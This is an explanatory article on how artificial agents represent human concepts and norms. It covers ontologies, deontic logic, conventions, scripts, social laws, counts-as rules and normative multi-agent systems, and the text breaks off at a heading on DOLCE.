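# Representing human concepts, expectations and conventions in the ontologies and norms of artificial agents

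## Ontologies, norms, conventions and expectations

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Agents that work among people need more than good sensors, because much of what people respond to does not show up in a camera image, such as the fact that a room is a library or that someone in it is a guest. Since the early 1990s, researchers have written down such knowledge for agents in two main forms, ontologies and norms. An ontology is an explicit, machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A norm is a standard that requires, permits or forbids an action in a context, and that members of a community follow and demand of each other. More recently, language models have learned many norms from text without anyone writing them out as rules.

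An agent would have to represent a lot to understand even a simple social situation. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) describe a person whose phone rings in a library. The person whispers "hold on", leaves, and takes the call outside in a normal voice. To make sense of the ringtone, the whisper and the walk to the door, an observer must know that the place is a library and that the phone's owner is a visitor there. The observer must also know that libraries have a rule of quiet, that people tolerate a brief whisper as an exception, that the caller expects an answer, and that the other readers expect silence. Sarathy and colleagues propose that the situation activates three norms in the owner's mind, namely that one should answer when someone calls, that one should not talk on the phone in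 a library, and that one may briefly whisper in a library.

### Classes, relations and axioms

In an ontology of this scene, *Library*, *Person* and *Phone* are classes, that is, kinds of thing. Relations link one thing to another: *locatedIn* links a person to a room, *owns* links a person to a phone. An axiom is a statement that the ontology's author lays down as true and from which a program can reason. Many ontologies express their axioms in a description logic, one of a family of logics that give up some of the expressive power of ordinary first-order logic so that a program can reliably finish its reasoning. A short axiom looks like this:

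LibraryVisitor ≡ Person ⊓ ∃locatedIn.Library

It means that a library visitor is exactly a person who is in at least one library. If someone enters the facts that Ana is a person, that Ana is in room 12 and that room 12 is a library, a reasoner, the program that draws the conclusions, will add that Ana is a library visitor.

The reasoner will also infer that the librarian is a library visitor. The author can repair this by excluding anyone whom a library employs. But description logics treat a missing fact as unknown, not as false, so the reasoner can no longer classify Ana as a visitor until someone states that no library employs her, which a person who walks in would presume without being told.

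OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is the standard language for writing such axioms in files that different programs can read. The World Wide Web Consortium published it in 2004 and a second version in 2009. OWL has no symbol for "ought". It also cannot by itself determine what makes room 12 a library, because that depends on the people who use the building and on what philosophers call "counts as" rules, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C".

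### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Deontic operators supply the missing "ought". They are logical symbols that mark an action or state as obligatory (O), permitted (P) or forbidden (F). One of them is enough to define the other two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out. Something is permitted if its negation is not obligatory, and forbidden if its negation is obligatory:

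P p = ¬O¬p

F p = O¬p

"Reading is permitted here" means that there is no obligation not to read. The operators for permission and obligation behave much like the logical symbols for possibility and necessity, except that whatever is necessary is also true, whereas people can and do break obligations. If an agent stored "libraries are quiet" as a fact about all libraries rather than as an obligation, it would have to conclude that it was not in a library when it heard someone yell.

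Sarathy and colleagues, who also measured which norms people attach to pictures of libraries and other places, write a norm as a conditional with the context on the left and the operator on the right:

in(library, X) ⇒ O state(X, quiet)

in(library, X) ⇒ P action(X, reading)

in(library, X) ⇒ F action(X, yelling)

The phone case is hard to write in this form because its norms can contradict each other. Suppose the ontology contains the sensible axiom that whispering into a phone is a kind of talking on the phone. Then not talking entails not whispering. In Standard Deontic Logic, the most studied system of this kind, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. The rule against talking therefore yields an obligation not to whisper, which contradicts the norm that allows a brief whisper. To avoid this, a designer could define "talking" narrowly enough to exclude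 a short whisper, or let a specific permission override a general prohibition, which Standard Deontic Logic has no means of doing.

The duty to answer also causes a problem if answering means talking, because talking in the library is then both obligatory and forbidden, which an axiom of the same logic rules out. The phone's owner avoids this conflict by going outside, without deciding which rule matters more. The condition in(library, X) is then false, so the prohibition no longer applies and only the duty to answer remains.

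### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis offered an explanation of why people keep to one large class of rules in the book *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis starts from coordination problems, situations in which people have more than one way to fit their actions together for mutual benefit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people, A and B, are on the phone when the line drops. Each would like the other to ring back and pay for the call, but would rather pay than not talk at all.

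| | B rings back | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A rings back** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The left-hand number in each cell is A's payoff and the right-hand number is B's. If both ring, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. In each of the other two cells, neither person can gain by switching alone. If B waits, for instance, A gets 1 by ringing and 0 by waiting. The payoffs don't favor either of these two cells over the other. The rules "whoever made the original call rings back" and "whoever received the call rings back" would settle which one they choose equally well.

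Under Lewis's definition, a regularity in how members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do, and there must be an alternative regularity that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

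Critics have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. Margaret Gilbert describes a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though hardly anyone in it still sends them. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention. Gilbert also objects that the definition contains no "ought". Lewis had anticipated this objection, arguing that conventions tend to become norms because people have reason to conform when they see that others expect and prefer it, and others will reproach them if they don't. Gilbert replies that tending to become a norm is not the same as being one.

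Tyler Burge's objection bears more directly on what an agent has to represent. Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, even though they know of no alternative. If Burge is right, an agent could take part in a convention without representing it as one and be no worse off than many people. Its only disadvantage would be having no reason to look for a different rule in another country.

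Quiet in a library does not fit Lewis's definition of convention well. The definition requires an alternative that would have served as well, and a reading room full of chatter is not one. A reader who thinks only of their own convenience might also do best to take calls at the desk while everyone else keeps silent, which makes this a conflict of interest rather than a coordination problem.

### Empirical and normative expectations

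*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), bases a theory of social norms on two sorts of expectation. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some people also need to believe that those others may punish or reward them.

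Bicchieri uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show how the expectations affect behaviour. In this game, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the library, cooperating would mean taking one's calls outside. A player who cares only about these payoffs defects whatever the other does. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting alone third and cooperating alone last. When two such people play, each does best by matching the other's choice. The dilemma has become a coordination game, and its outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do.

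The same distinction separates norms from habits. Many people add milk to their coffee, but nobody insists that the next customer do the same, so *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* classifies the practice as a widespread preference. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm, because customers expect it of one another. Bicchieri tests such cases by asking what people would do if their expectations changed. Bicchieri would go on brushing teeth in the morning whether or not anyone else did, and a milk drinker would presumably go on taking milk even if everyone else in the café switched to black coffee. Few customers would stay in line if everyone else were pushing towards the counter.

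An agent that only watches behaviour will have trouble here, since milk and queues are both common in cafés. Sometimes it will also have little or no chance to see people follow a norm. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. Their norm of returning favours shaped what they did, but an observer would rarely have seen anyone return one.

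*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* uses a working definition under which a norm exists only if enough people follow it. In Bicchieri's account, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it, as long as enough people would follow it if they expected others to. If people stopped sending thank-you notes, an agent built on the working definition would drop the rule about them, while one built on Bicchieri's definition would keep it for as long as people remained ready to follow it again.

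Some rules do not depend on expectations in this way. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, observes that "nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but no one accepts "all my fellow soldiers did it" as an excuse for murder. People follow social norms conditionally and regard moral norms as unconditional, though Bicchieri grants that the line between them may not be sharp.

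### Scripts

Artificial intelligence researchers had a way to store empirical expectations well before they worked much on norms. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the script, a structure for knowledge about mundane situations, and a program called SAM that used scripts to understand. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* describes their best-known example, the restaurant, from the customer's point of view. The script has roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier), a reason for going (hunger) and four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each scene is a chain of simple acts, each of which makes the next possible. The customer goes in, finds a table, sits down, receives a menu, and so on until the cashier receives the money.

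A program activates the script when a story contains words such as "restaurant" or "diner" and someone in it wants a meal, so a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant should not activate it. The program then matches each sentence of the story to a step in the script and assumes the steps in between. If John went into a restaurant and ordered a hamburger, the program infers that he also sat down. The script also explains why a story can mention "the waitress" without first introducing her.

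Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, tested whether people hold such scripts in memory. They asked Stanford students to list what people generally do at a restaurant. The 33 lists contained 730 mentions of actions, and only four were of an action that no other student listed. In a later experiment, 18 students read short stories that each left out many steps of a script, then tried to recall the stories as exactly as they could. Between 19 and 31 percent of the actions they wrote down belonged to the script or a close variant of it but had not appeared in the story. This suggests that people, or at least American students in the 1970s, fill in missing steps. The experiments tested only people, so they are not evidence about SAM.

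Scripts store what normally happens but are poor at representing what ought to happen. The restaurant script treats looking at the menu and paying the cashier as entries of the same type, although a customer who skips the menu is probably a regular and one who leaves without paying is stealing. Schank singles out eating and paying as the crucial parts that define the script, but this does little to identify obligations, because customers are free to leave their food untouched. Scripts also handle surprises poorly, such as a phone ringing in a library. For situations without a script, Schank falls back on plans, which involve reasoning from people's goals to the acts that might achieve them.

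### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Scripts let a program follow a story, but an agent also has to decide what to do. A widely used design for this is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain it with a system for managing arriving aircraft, then on trial at Sydney airport. The system's beliefs are its current information, such as wind reports from a few of the aircraft, and may be incomplete or out of date. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and getting the most out of the runway, which may conflict. Its intentions are the course of action it has settled on. Storing intentions lets the system keep to a plan until something important changes. This matters because the wind changes while the system computes, so it would run out of time to act if it always reconsidered, and would carry on with a plan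 that no longer works if it never did. Rao and Georgeff argue that all three components are necessary in domains like this one, but expressly do not argue that they are adequate. The three components do not include norms, for example. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* sketches how norms might connect to an agent's planning: prescriptions create goals, permissions confirm goals that the agent already has, and prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal by forbidden means.

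### Three claims about understanding

A designer who says that a BDI agent understands libraries as people do, because it has a class *Library* and a handful of norms, is treating three claims as one. Each claim needs its own evidence.

We cannot tell from the label *Library* in an agent's ontology whether the agent has the human concept of a library. If someone replaced *Library* with *K17* throughout an OWL file, a reasoner would draw the same conclusions. Any grasp the agent has of the concept lies in the distinctions its representation draws and the links it makes, such as those between libraries and borrowing or between readers and their wish for quiet.

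That the agent applies the concept where people apply it is a different claim, and testing it requires cases, especially awkward ones such as a bookshop with armchairs, the entrance hall of a library, or a reading room on the night of a staff party. Few guests at the party would whisper, even though the reading room is still a library by location, because place is only one part of a context. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* also lists the time, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role.

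Another claim is that the agent draws the same conclusions as people. Someone who watched the phone's owner walk out would probably conclude that the owner was being considerate, that the call outside broke no rule, and that the same call at a desk would have drawn some glares. The experiments of Bower and colleagues suggest testing the claim by giving people and the agent the same incomplete description and comparing what each adds.

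An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. An image classifier may label photographs of libraries as reliably as people do without associating any norms with them. A rule-based robot may have all the rules of a library but mistakenly enforce them in a bookshop. When designers write both the scene and the rules, a successful run shows only that the program follows their rules. To find out whether others would call that scene a library, or expect the same things of the people in it, the designers have to ask other people.

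## Social laws and "counts as" rules, from 1992

Some of the earliest norms for artificial agents were for settings without people, so they raised no question of how people would see a scene. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992), in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, proposed "social laws", restrictions on behaviour shared by all agents in a group. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, developed the idea for mobile robots, with laws that the designers fix before any robot starts to move. They had in mind a plan to fill a new building at Stanford with a hundred or so robots, which members of the department would program individually, much as they used their workstations.

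A social law slightly restricts each programmer's freedom and removes much of the work of preventing and resolving conflicts between robots. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on, and they don't have to negotiate who gives way. Without social laws, one programmer could write the software for all the robots, but would have to foresee every way in which they might obstruct each other, and might have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, everyone could program freely and leave the robots to resolve conflicts as they arose, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller. The robots might then have to negotiate at every step, or the controller might receive more appeals than it could handle.

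Keeping right meets one of Lewis's conditions for a convention, since keeping left would have worked as well. But Lewis also requires everyone to expect everyone else to conform, and here only the programmers have such expectations. Each programmer obeys the law and assumes that the others will too, while the robots just have no plans that involve driving on the left.

### Traffic laws on a grid

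Shoham and Tennenholtz model the building as a grid of n by n squares, where two robots on the same square have collided. A step to a neighbouring square takes one unit of time and one of energy, or somewhat more if the robot starts from rest. Robots without sensors can avoid all collisions under a law that makes them all follow the same snaking loop through every square and never stop. But this law is a poor one, because on a 100 by 100 grid a robot must take almost 10,000 steps to reach the square just behind it.

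Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can follow a better law. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the squares, with rows running alternately right and left and columns alternately down and up. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and robots on columns have priority in a tie. Further clauses limit the number of turns and prescribe a route through the blocks between the streets. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that robots under this law never collide, and that a trip that takes a lone robot t steps takes at most about t + 2n steps when other robots are present. A trip of n steps can therefore take up to about three times as long. The proof assumes that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n, and that every programmer obeys the law.

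Shoham and Tennenholtz observe that any law presupposes some abilities, and that a law against dumping garbage in public places presupposes an agent that can identify garbage and public places. The robots on the grid need to know only their own coordinates. Shoham and Tennenholtz also suggest laws for robots that assemble things, such as returning public tools to their places. These robots would need to know more, because nothing in a wrench's shape or position makes it public.

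### Violations that the model cannot contain

In the general version of the theory, a constraint is a pair (a, φ), where a is an action and φ is a condition under which the law forbids it. A social law, sl, is a set of such pairs. A function T gives the states in which an agent may end up if it takes action a in state s under that law. If φ is true in s, then

T(s, a, sl) = ∅

The symbol on the right is the empty set, so the model has no state that follows a forbidden action. This makes planning easier, because a robot's planner never has to consider that an oncoming robot may be on the wrong side. But if a robot with a bad wheel drifts to the left, an agent that reasons only with this model cannot classify the drift as a violation or decide whether to slow down, report it or overlook it.

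Deontic operators fill this gap, since an obligation can hold while someone breaks it. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) say that deontic logic dominates models of norms for lack of other ways to describe behaviour that is illegal but possible. Not every later system used deontic logic. An electronic institution is a software environment, such as an auction house for trading programs, whose designers specify the roles agents can take and the moves open to each role. In ISLANDER, a tool for designing such institutions, agents cannot violate the norms. The tool instead checks that the agents keep to the institution's definition and do not get stuck. The same is true of S-MOISE+, an organisational framework that describes roles, groups and the links between them separately from the agents that fill them.

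Ruling out violations is reasonable where agents can act only by sending messages, because the software can reject a message that breaks a rule. It can't block a physical act, such as a footballer's handball, in the same way. Tomic and colleagues report that researchers generally agree that in open systems, where agents come from different makers, an agent may decide to break a norm because it prefers to accept the penalty. An open normative multi-agent system has to represent a violation to penalize it.

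Social laws also leave out what an act means. A robot standing still at a junction may be giving way, waiting for a delivery or out of order, and its coordinates are the same in each case. The ought-operators do not help, because an agent with the rule "F action(X, bidding)" still has to work out whether a person who just lifted an arm was bidding.

### Brute facts and institutional facts

The philosopher John Searle's account of such meanings became the starting point for most later work. In *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers trace more than two decades of attempts to make it precise. Searle separates regulative rules, which govern activities that could exist without them, from constitutive rules, which make an activity possible. The robots could move around their grid without traffic laws, but two people pushing pieces of wood around a board could not checkmate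 each other without the rules of chess.

The positions of chess pieces are brute facts, which hold whatever rules anyone accepts, while checkmate is an institutional fact, which holds only because of a community's rules. Constitutive rules, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C", lead from brute facts to institutional ones. For example, a certain arrangement of pieces counts as checkmate in chess, and putting a piece of paper in a box counts as voting in an election.

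The X term in Searle's formula can already be institutional, as a promise is in his own example "to make a promise is to undertake an obligation". Amedeo Conte, a philosopher of law, objected that Searle was using one name for several kinds of rule. A programmer has to distinguish them, because some rules start from what a sensor can detect and others start from the output of earlier rules. Governatori and Rotolo give a legal example of each in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*. Destroying a receipt, a physical act, can count as freeing a debtor from a debt. A contract that one person signs in another's name can count as a contract by that other person, and both sides of this rule are institutional.

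The philosopher Frank Hindriks added that a constitutive rule makes no difference unless something follows from Y. Counting the Federal Reserve's bills as money would be pointless if people could do nothing with them that they could not do with other paper. Hindriks therefore extends the formula to a chain from X to Y to Z, where Z is what the status allows or requires. Sileno and colleagues also draw attention to Boer's point that people do not always intend what their acts count as. Bidders intend to make bids, but a thief does not take a wallet in order to count as a thief. An agent therefore cannot rely on people's goals to discover what their acts count as.

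### Logics of counting-as

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot made the formula usable in a formal system in 1996. They introduced a conditional, A ⇒ₛ B, which means that in institution s, the state of affairs or action A is enough for the institution to establish B. A companion operator, Dₛ, marks what the institution recognises. Together they allow this inference:

A ⇒ₛ B

A

therefore Dₛ B

In an auction, A could be "Ana raises a hand" and B "Ana makes a bid". The conclusion is that the auction house recognises a bid, not simply that there is one, and this difference is deliberate. As Governatori and Rotolo explain, Jones and Sergot's Dₛ is a modal operator of a standard type called KD. This means that an institution cannot recognise both a statement and its negation, but it can recognise something false, as a land registry may when it still lists an owner who died last night.

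Jones and Sergot built ⇒ₛ to block an inference that an ordinary "if ... then" allows. In classical logic, "if p then q" entails "if p then q or r", whatever r is. Their example is a wedding. The words "I pronounce you man and wife" count as a way of guaranteeing that the couple are married. It would be bizarre to conclude that they also count as a way of guaranteeing that either the couple are married or Nixon is impeached. The either/or statement is true if the couple are married, but no institution gave the registrar a power to guarantee that statement.

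Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, in *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules*, start from a different idea, which is that counting-as statements classify things. On this view, "bicycles count as vehicles" is close to the axioms of an ontology, which place one class inside another, except that it holds only in a context. They separate three readings of Searle's formula and express them in modal logic. Write [c]φ for "φ holds in every situation that fits the rules of context c", and [u]φ for "φ holds in every situation whatever". The weakest reading, contextual classification, is then

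[c](X → Y)

Proper contextual classification adds that the link does not hold everywhere:

[c](X → Y) ∧ ¬[u](X → Y)

X → Y is a constitutive rule only if it is also one of the rules that define the context, not merely a consequence of them.

### One bicycle and two parks

Suppose the towns of Westbury and Eastbury both post "no vehicles" signs at their park gates. Westbury's bylaws count anything that carries people or goods as a vehicle, but Eastbury's count it only if it is motorised. Ana rides an ordinary bicycle to each park.

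In Westbury, the reasoning runs as follows:

[u](bicycle → conveyance)

[west](conveyance → vehicle)

therefore [west](bicycle → vehicle)

The first line holds in every situation, including those that fit Westbury's rules, where it combines with the second. As Sileno and colleagues show, Davide Grossi used the same pattern to distinguish a council's general rule from the particular classification that follows from it. The sign then serves as Hindriks's Z, and the agent concludes that Ana may not ride in.

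In Eastbury, every vehicle has a motor and an ordinary bicycle has none, so [east](bicycle → ¬vehicle) follows. The sign is identical to Westbury's but does not apply to Ana. An agent that copied only the prohibition from one town to the other would miss the rules for what counts as a vehicle, which differ between the towns.

| Statement | Westbury | Eastbury |
|---|---|---|
| A bicycle is a conveyance | Follows | Follows |
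| A bicycle is a vehicle | Follows | The opposite follows |
| The sign forbids bicycles | Follows | Does not follow |
| Cycling in the park is permitted | The opposite follows | Does not follow |

In the bottom right cell, the agent does not conclude that cycling is permitted, because it knows only that this sign does not forbid it. Eastbury may have another bylaw about bicycles on footpaths. To draw that conclusion, the agent would need a further rule that whatever the town has not forbidden is permitted. If Eastbury had never defined "vehicle", the agent could not have concluded either that bicycles are vehicles there or that they are not.

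The three readings can also be distinguished in this example. "Bicycles count as vehicles in Westbury" is a proper contextual classification, because it does not hold across the town line. It is not a constitutive rule, because the council wrote only the general rule about conveyances. "Bicycles count as conveyances in Westbury" is only a contextual classification, because its truth does not depend on being in Westbury. An agent can use these distinctions to decide which conclusions to drop when it leaves town.

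They also rule out chaining, which a program can normally do with class memberships: if all As are Bs and all Bs are Cs, then all As are Cs. Suppose Westbury's rules also make every vehicle a conveyance, while a third town counts market stalls as vehicles to keep them off the grass. In Westbury, bicycles properly count as vehicles and vehicles properly count as conveyances, but bicycles do not properly count as conveyances, because they are conveyances everywhere.

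A designer using plain OWL could define two classes, *WestburyVehicle* and *EastburyVehicle*. This gives the right answers about Ana but does not record that both councils use the same concept and draw its boundary differently. The designer could instead put the bylaws themselves into the ontology as things one can describe, as Descriptions and Situations did from 2003.

### Exceptions and events

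Classification is strict, so adding information to the left-hand side of a rule never cancels its conclusion. This causes problems in a park. If all bicycles are vehicles in Westbury, so is a two-year-old's bicycle with stabilisers, and so is a white-painted one chained to the railings as a memorial. Governatori and Rotolo argue that with counting-as, extra information can cancel a conclusion. Raising one hand at an auction may count as a bid, but not if the person is also scratching their head.

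They use defeasible logic, in which some rules hold only until a better reason turns up. A ranking decides between rules that conflict. For Westbury, one might write:

r1: bicycle ⇒ vehicle

r2: bicycle, for a toddler ⇒ not vehicle

r2 > r1

To establish a conclusion, the program must find a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must either fail to apply or be outranked. Ana's bicycle triggers only r1, so it is a vehicle. The toddler's bicycle triggers both rules, and r2 outranks r1, so it is not a vehicle. Without the ranking in the third line, the program would reach neither conclusion about the toddler's bicycle. The logic also has "defeaters", rules that can block a conclusion but never establish one. A defeater would suit head-scratching at an auction, which is a reason to doubt that someone bid but not proof that they did not.

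Sileno and colleagues raise a different objection to treating counting-as as classification. While "bikes count as vehicles" describes a standing relation between two classes, "raising a hand counts as making a bid" describes an event that creates something. The bid remains after the bidder lowers their hand, but an agent that continually re-evaluated "hand raised → bid" would lose the bid at that point.

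Their remedy is an extended Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for facts and transitions use up some tokens and produce others. Raising a hand triggers a transition that produces a bid token, which stays until another transition, such as a higher bid, removes it. A separate part of the net handles standing classifications. They conclude that neither a logical conditional nor a causal link fully captures the relation between brute and institutional facts, and turn to supervenience, the idea that there can be no difference at one level without some difference at the level beneath. A simpler lesson is probably enough for a robot in a park, namely that an agent that sees only the present can classify a bicycle but cannot tell whether its rider bought a permit this morning.

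### Trees as goalposts

The logics above assume that someone has already told the agent which things are bicycles and which acts are bids. Tomic and colleagues built a framework for this step. They wanted robots from different manufacturers to take part in human activities the robots weren't designed for, so they described the activity and the physical setting separately and then connected the two.

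An institution, in their sense, has four parts: artifacts, roles, actions and norms. In football, the artifacts include a ball, a field and two goals. The roles include goalkeeper, player and referee, and the actions include attacking and defending. A norm attaches a qualifier, such as "must" or "inside", to one or more triples of a role, an action, and an artifact or another role:

must((goalkeeper, defend, ownGoal))

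mustNot((referee, play, footballField))

inside((player, plays, footballField))

A cardinality norm sets the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role, such as one goalkeeper per team. Nothing in the institution refers to any particular person, ball or place.

The domain describes what is physically there. It lists agents, objects, behaviours such as walking and kicking, and "affordances", which are the behaviours each agent can perform with each object. It also has state variables for anything that changes over time, such as the ball's position.

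Grounding connects an institution to a domain. Tomic and colleagues give the example of children in a meadow who decide to play football. Two trees become the goalposts, the meadow the field, Tom the goalkeeper, and kicking the ball at the goal a way to attack. Each pair is a counting-as statement with the game as its context. An object can stand for several artifacts, but each agent has exactly one role. If robots replace the children, the institution stays the same and only the domain and the grounding change.

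The framework then offers two checks. The first is whether a grounding is admissible, which requires that every agent can do what its role obliges it to do and that each role has a suitable number of agents. For example, a legless robot can be a player if pushing the ball counts as kicking it. The second is whether a trajectory, the record of how the state variables change from start to finish, adheres to the institution by satisfying every norm. The program tests this by turning the norms into constraints and looking for a contradiction.

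The worked example is a purchase. A small humanoid robot called Nao gives Sally cash, and Sally takes it. In one version, Sally then hands over a battery, and the trajectory passes. In the other, she hands back the cash, and the trajectory fails because cash does not count as goods. Unlike the traffic model, this framework can represent a violation, but it returns a verdict only on the whole sequence. Someone watching the second version would probably take it for a refund, or guess that Sally had run out of batteries, and would not think anyone had done wrong. To interpret the exchange as a refund, the program would also need a refund institution and a reason to switch to it.

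Tomic and colleagues recognise and name this problem. They list the tasks that arise when different parts of the framework are unknown. An agent that does not know the grounding has to work out, for example, the role of a person standing in front of a goal. If it also has to find the right institution, it must decide whether two people with a ball are playing football, basketball or tennis. People are good at these tasks, which matter most for understanding a scene. The paper defines them but concentrates on verification, in which the program receives the institution, the domain, the grounding, the meaning of the norms and the trajectory.

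The demonstration with real robots used a chasing game instead of football. In a laboratory fitted out as a home, a "runner" had to visit letters marked on the floor and say a word that began with each, while a "catcher" gave chase. A planner worked out what two robots should do, and the robots carried out the plan. The catcher used radio tags in the floor to move towards a tag reader on the runner. A child then replaced the robot runner. Players can wear the reader in a special shoe, and the swap changed only one entry of the grounding in the formal description.

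This shows that one written set of norms can drive behaviour with different players. Tomic and colleagues report no measurements, such as how many games the robots completed or how the child understood what the catcher was doing. The formal rules also differ from the game a child would recognise. Under the paper's definition of "must", an agent satisfies an obligation by performing a matching behaviour at least once. For "catch", that behaviour is following the trail of tags, so a catcher that followed the runner for a second and then stopped would have met its obligation. Tomic and colleagues allow for other definitions, such as one that requires the behaviour throughout, but that isn't quite right either, because the catcher would have to chase forever.

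### Who decides what counts

Someone has to write the norms of football, pair the trees with the goalposts and decide that a conveyance is a vehicle. Human institutions also depend on people to do this kind of work. Councils write bylaws, and referees decide whether the ball crossed the line. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the park rule famous in 1958 by asking whether it covered bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, and he was writing about human judges. If people need officials to settle such cases, a robot that needs them is not obviously worse off.

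The reply works well for chess, auctions and warehouses, where whoever writes the rules decides what counts. Writing those rules in logic also helps, because it forces the writer to notice that "vehicle" needs a definition. The reply also works for some regulative rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz asked whether a program could find social laws by itself, given the agents' possible states, actions and goals. In general this problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves all cases quickly as they grow, but it becomes tractable under certain restrictions. Such a program could replace the person who writes a traffic law. The law it found would let the robots reach their goals, but it might differ from the one that people in the building already follow.

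Separating norms from grounding saves work, because the same account of football serves both children and robots, but borderline cases remain. Trees used as goalposts have no crossbar, so a ball will eventually pass between them well above the goalkeeper's head. The children will argue briefly, agree on a limit such as "as high as Tom can reach", and carry on. A robot with a complete grounding of posts, field and roles has no entry for this case, and its designer could add one only after thinking of it. Defeasible rules have the same limitation, since they handle an exception well but only once someone has written it down.

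People may also depart from written rules that are clear. Sileno and colleagues describe a division in legal philosophy over whether constitutive rules exist only as part of an ongoing practice or can exist before anyone acts on them. They also point out that people often play games without knowing the rules, by copying others or making up their own versions. An agent that loads Westbury's bylaws relies on the written rules. If the wardens have waved cyclists through for years and everyone expects bicycles on the main path, the agent will still classify each cyclist as an offender. That conclusion follows from the bylaws, but nobody else in the park will see the cyclists that way. The formula "X counts as Y in C" leaves out the empirical and normative expectations that Bicchieri describes, unless a designer includes them in C. Work on social practices, from 2014, instead placed counting-as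 rules inside the routines that people follow.

### Norms for teams of people and software agents

In a more recent proposal, a language model does part of the interpretation. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, December 2025) describes software teams in 2035, in which a few people work with tens or hundreds of artificial agents that specialise in design, coding or testing. Like the aircraft system of Rao and Georgeff, the agents have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also have a memory and a language model that they can query when their written rules don't cover a situation. Explicit obligations, prohibitions and permissions govern the team.

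Each norm has four fields: a subject, an object, a condition and a consequence. One example norm obliges the testing agent to check for privacy leaks whenever the coding agent has finished a task. The agents apply their norms when they choose goals, when they choose plans and while they act. A coding agent should drop or revise a goal that entails storing user data if a norm forbids that. It should discard any plan that writes a secret access key directly into the code. While it acts, a monitor should catch accidents, such as a badly configured library that records users' IP addresses, and trigger a repair. Dam and colleagues thus expect violations and plan for them, whereas the designers of social laws ruled them out.

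Members of the team also make commitments to each other, in the form C(x, y, r, u): x commits to y that if r holds, u will come about. If the human team leader tells the coding agent "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours" (a pull request is a proposed change to the code), the language model should translate this into

C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, PR_Submitted, Review_Within_24h)

If a commitment fails, the system can create a new one, for instance by passing the task to someone else. But the formula may not capture what the team leader meant. A colleague would understand the promise to be about one particular change, and would make allowances if the leader fell ill overnight. The formula doesn't specify a particular change, so it could also cover every later one.

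The proposal also relies on "counts as" rules, although it has no separate notation for them. The monitor can catch the logged IP addresses only if something has classified them as private data, and countries' laws differ on whether they are, much as the two towns differ about bicycles. Dam and colleagues want their agents to take account of jurisdiction and update their norms as laws change. They suggest extracting the first norms from project policies, domain knowledge and ethical frameworks, with developers helping to write them.

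They have not tested whether any of this works. By the time of publication, they had built the core of the individual agent, which joins the language model to the beliefs, desires, intentions and memory. They planned to implement the reasoning about norms across a team, compare such a team with single agents, and try out the commitments with professional developers later. For the study with developers, they intend to use a questionnaire based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard framework for asking whether people find a tool useful and easy to use. Developers might well find an agent useful and easy to use even if it interpreted their promises quite differently from how they meant them.

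## Ontologies of roles, norms and values, from 2003

"TeamLead" in the commitment formula of Dam and colleagues is a role, and a plain ontology handles roles badly. Ana can stop leading the team and still be Ana, whereas a dog cannot stop being a dog and go on living. If a designer makes *TeamLead* a subclass of *Person*, just as *Dog* is a subclass of *Animal*, the class will be empty whenever nobody leads the team, and the ontology will contain no individual that the designer could describe as vacant. If a software agent takes the job, a reasoner will infer that the software is a person.

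### DOLCE and the teacher of class 2C

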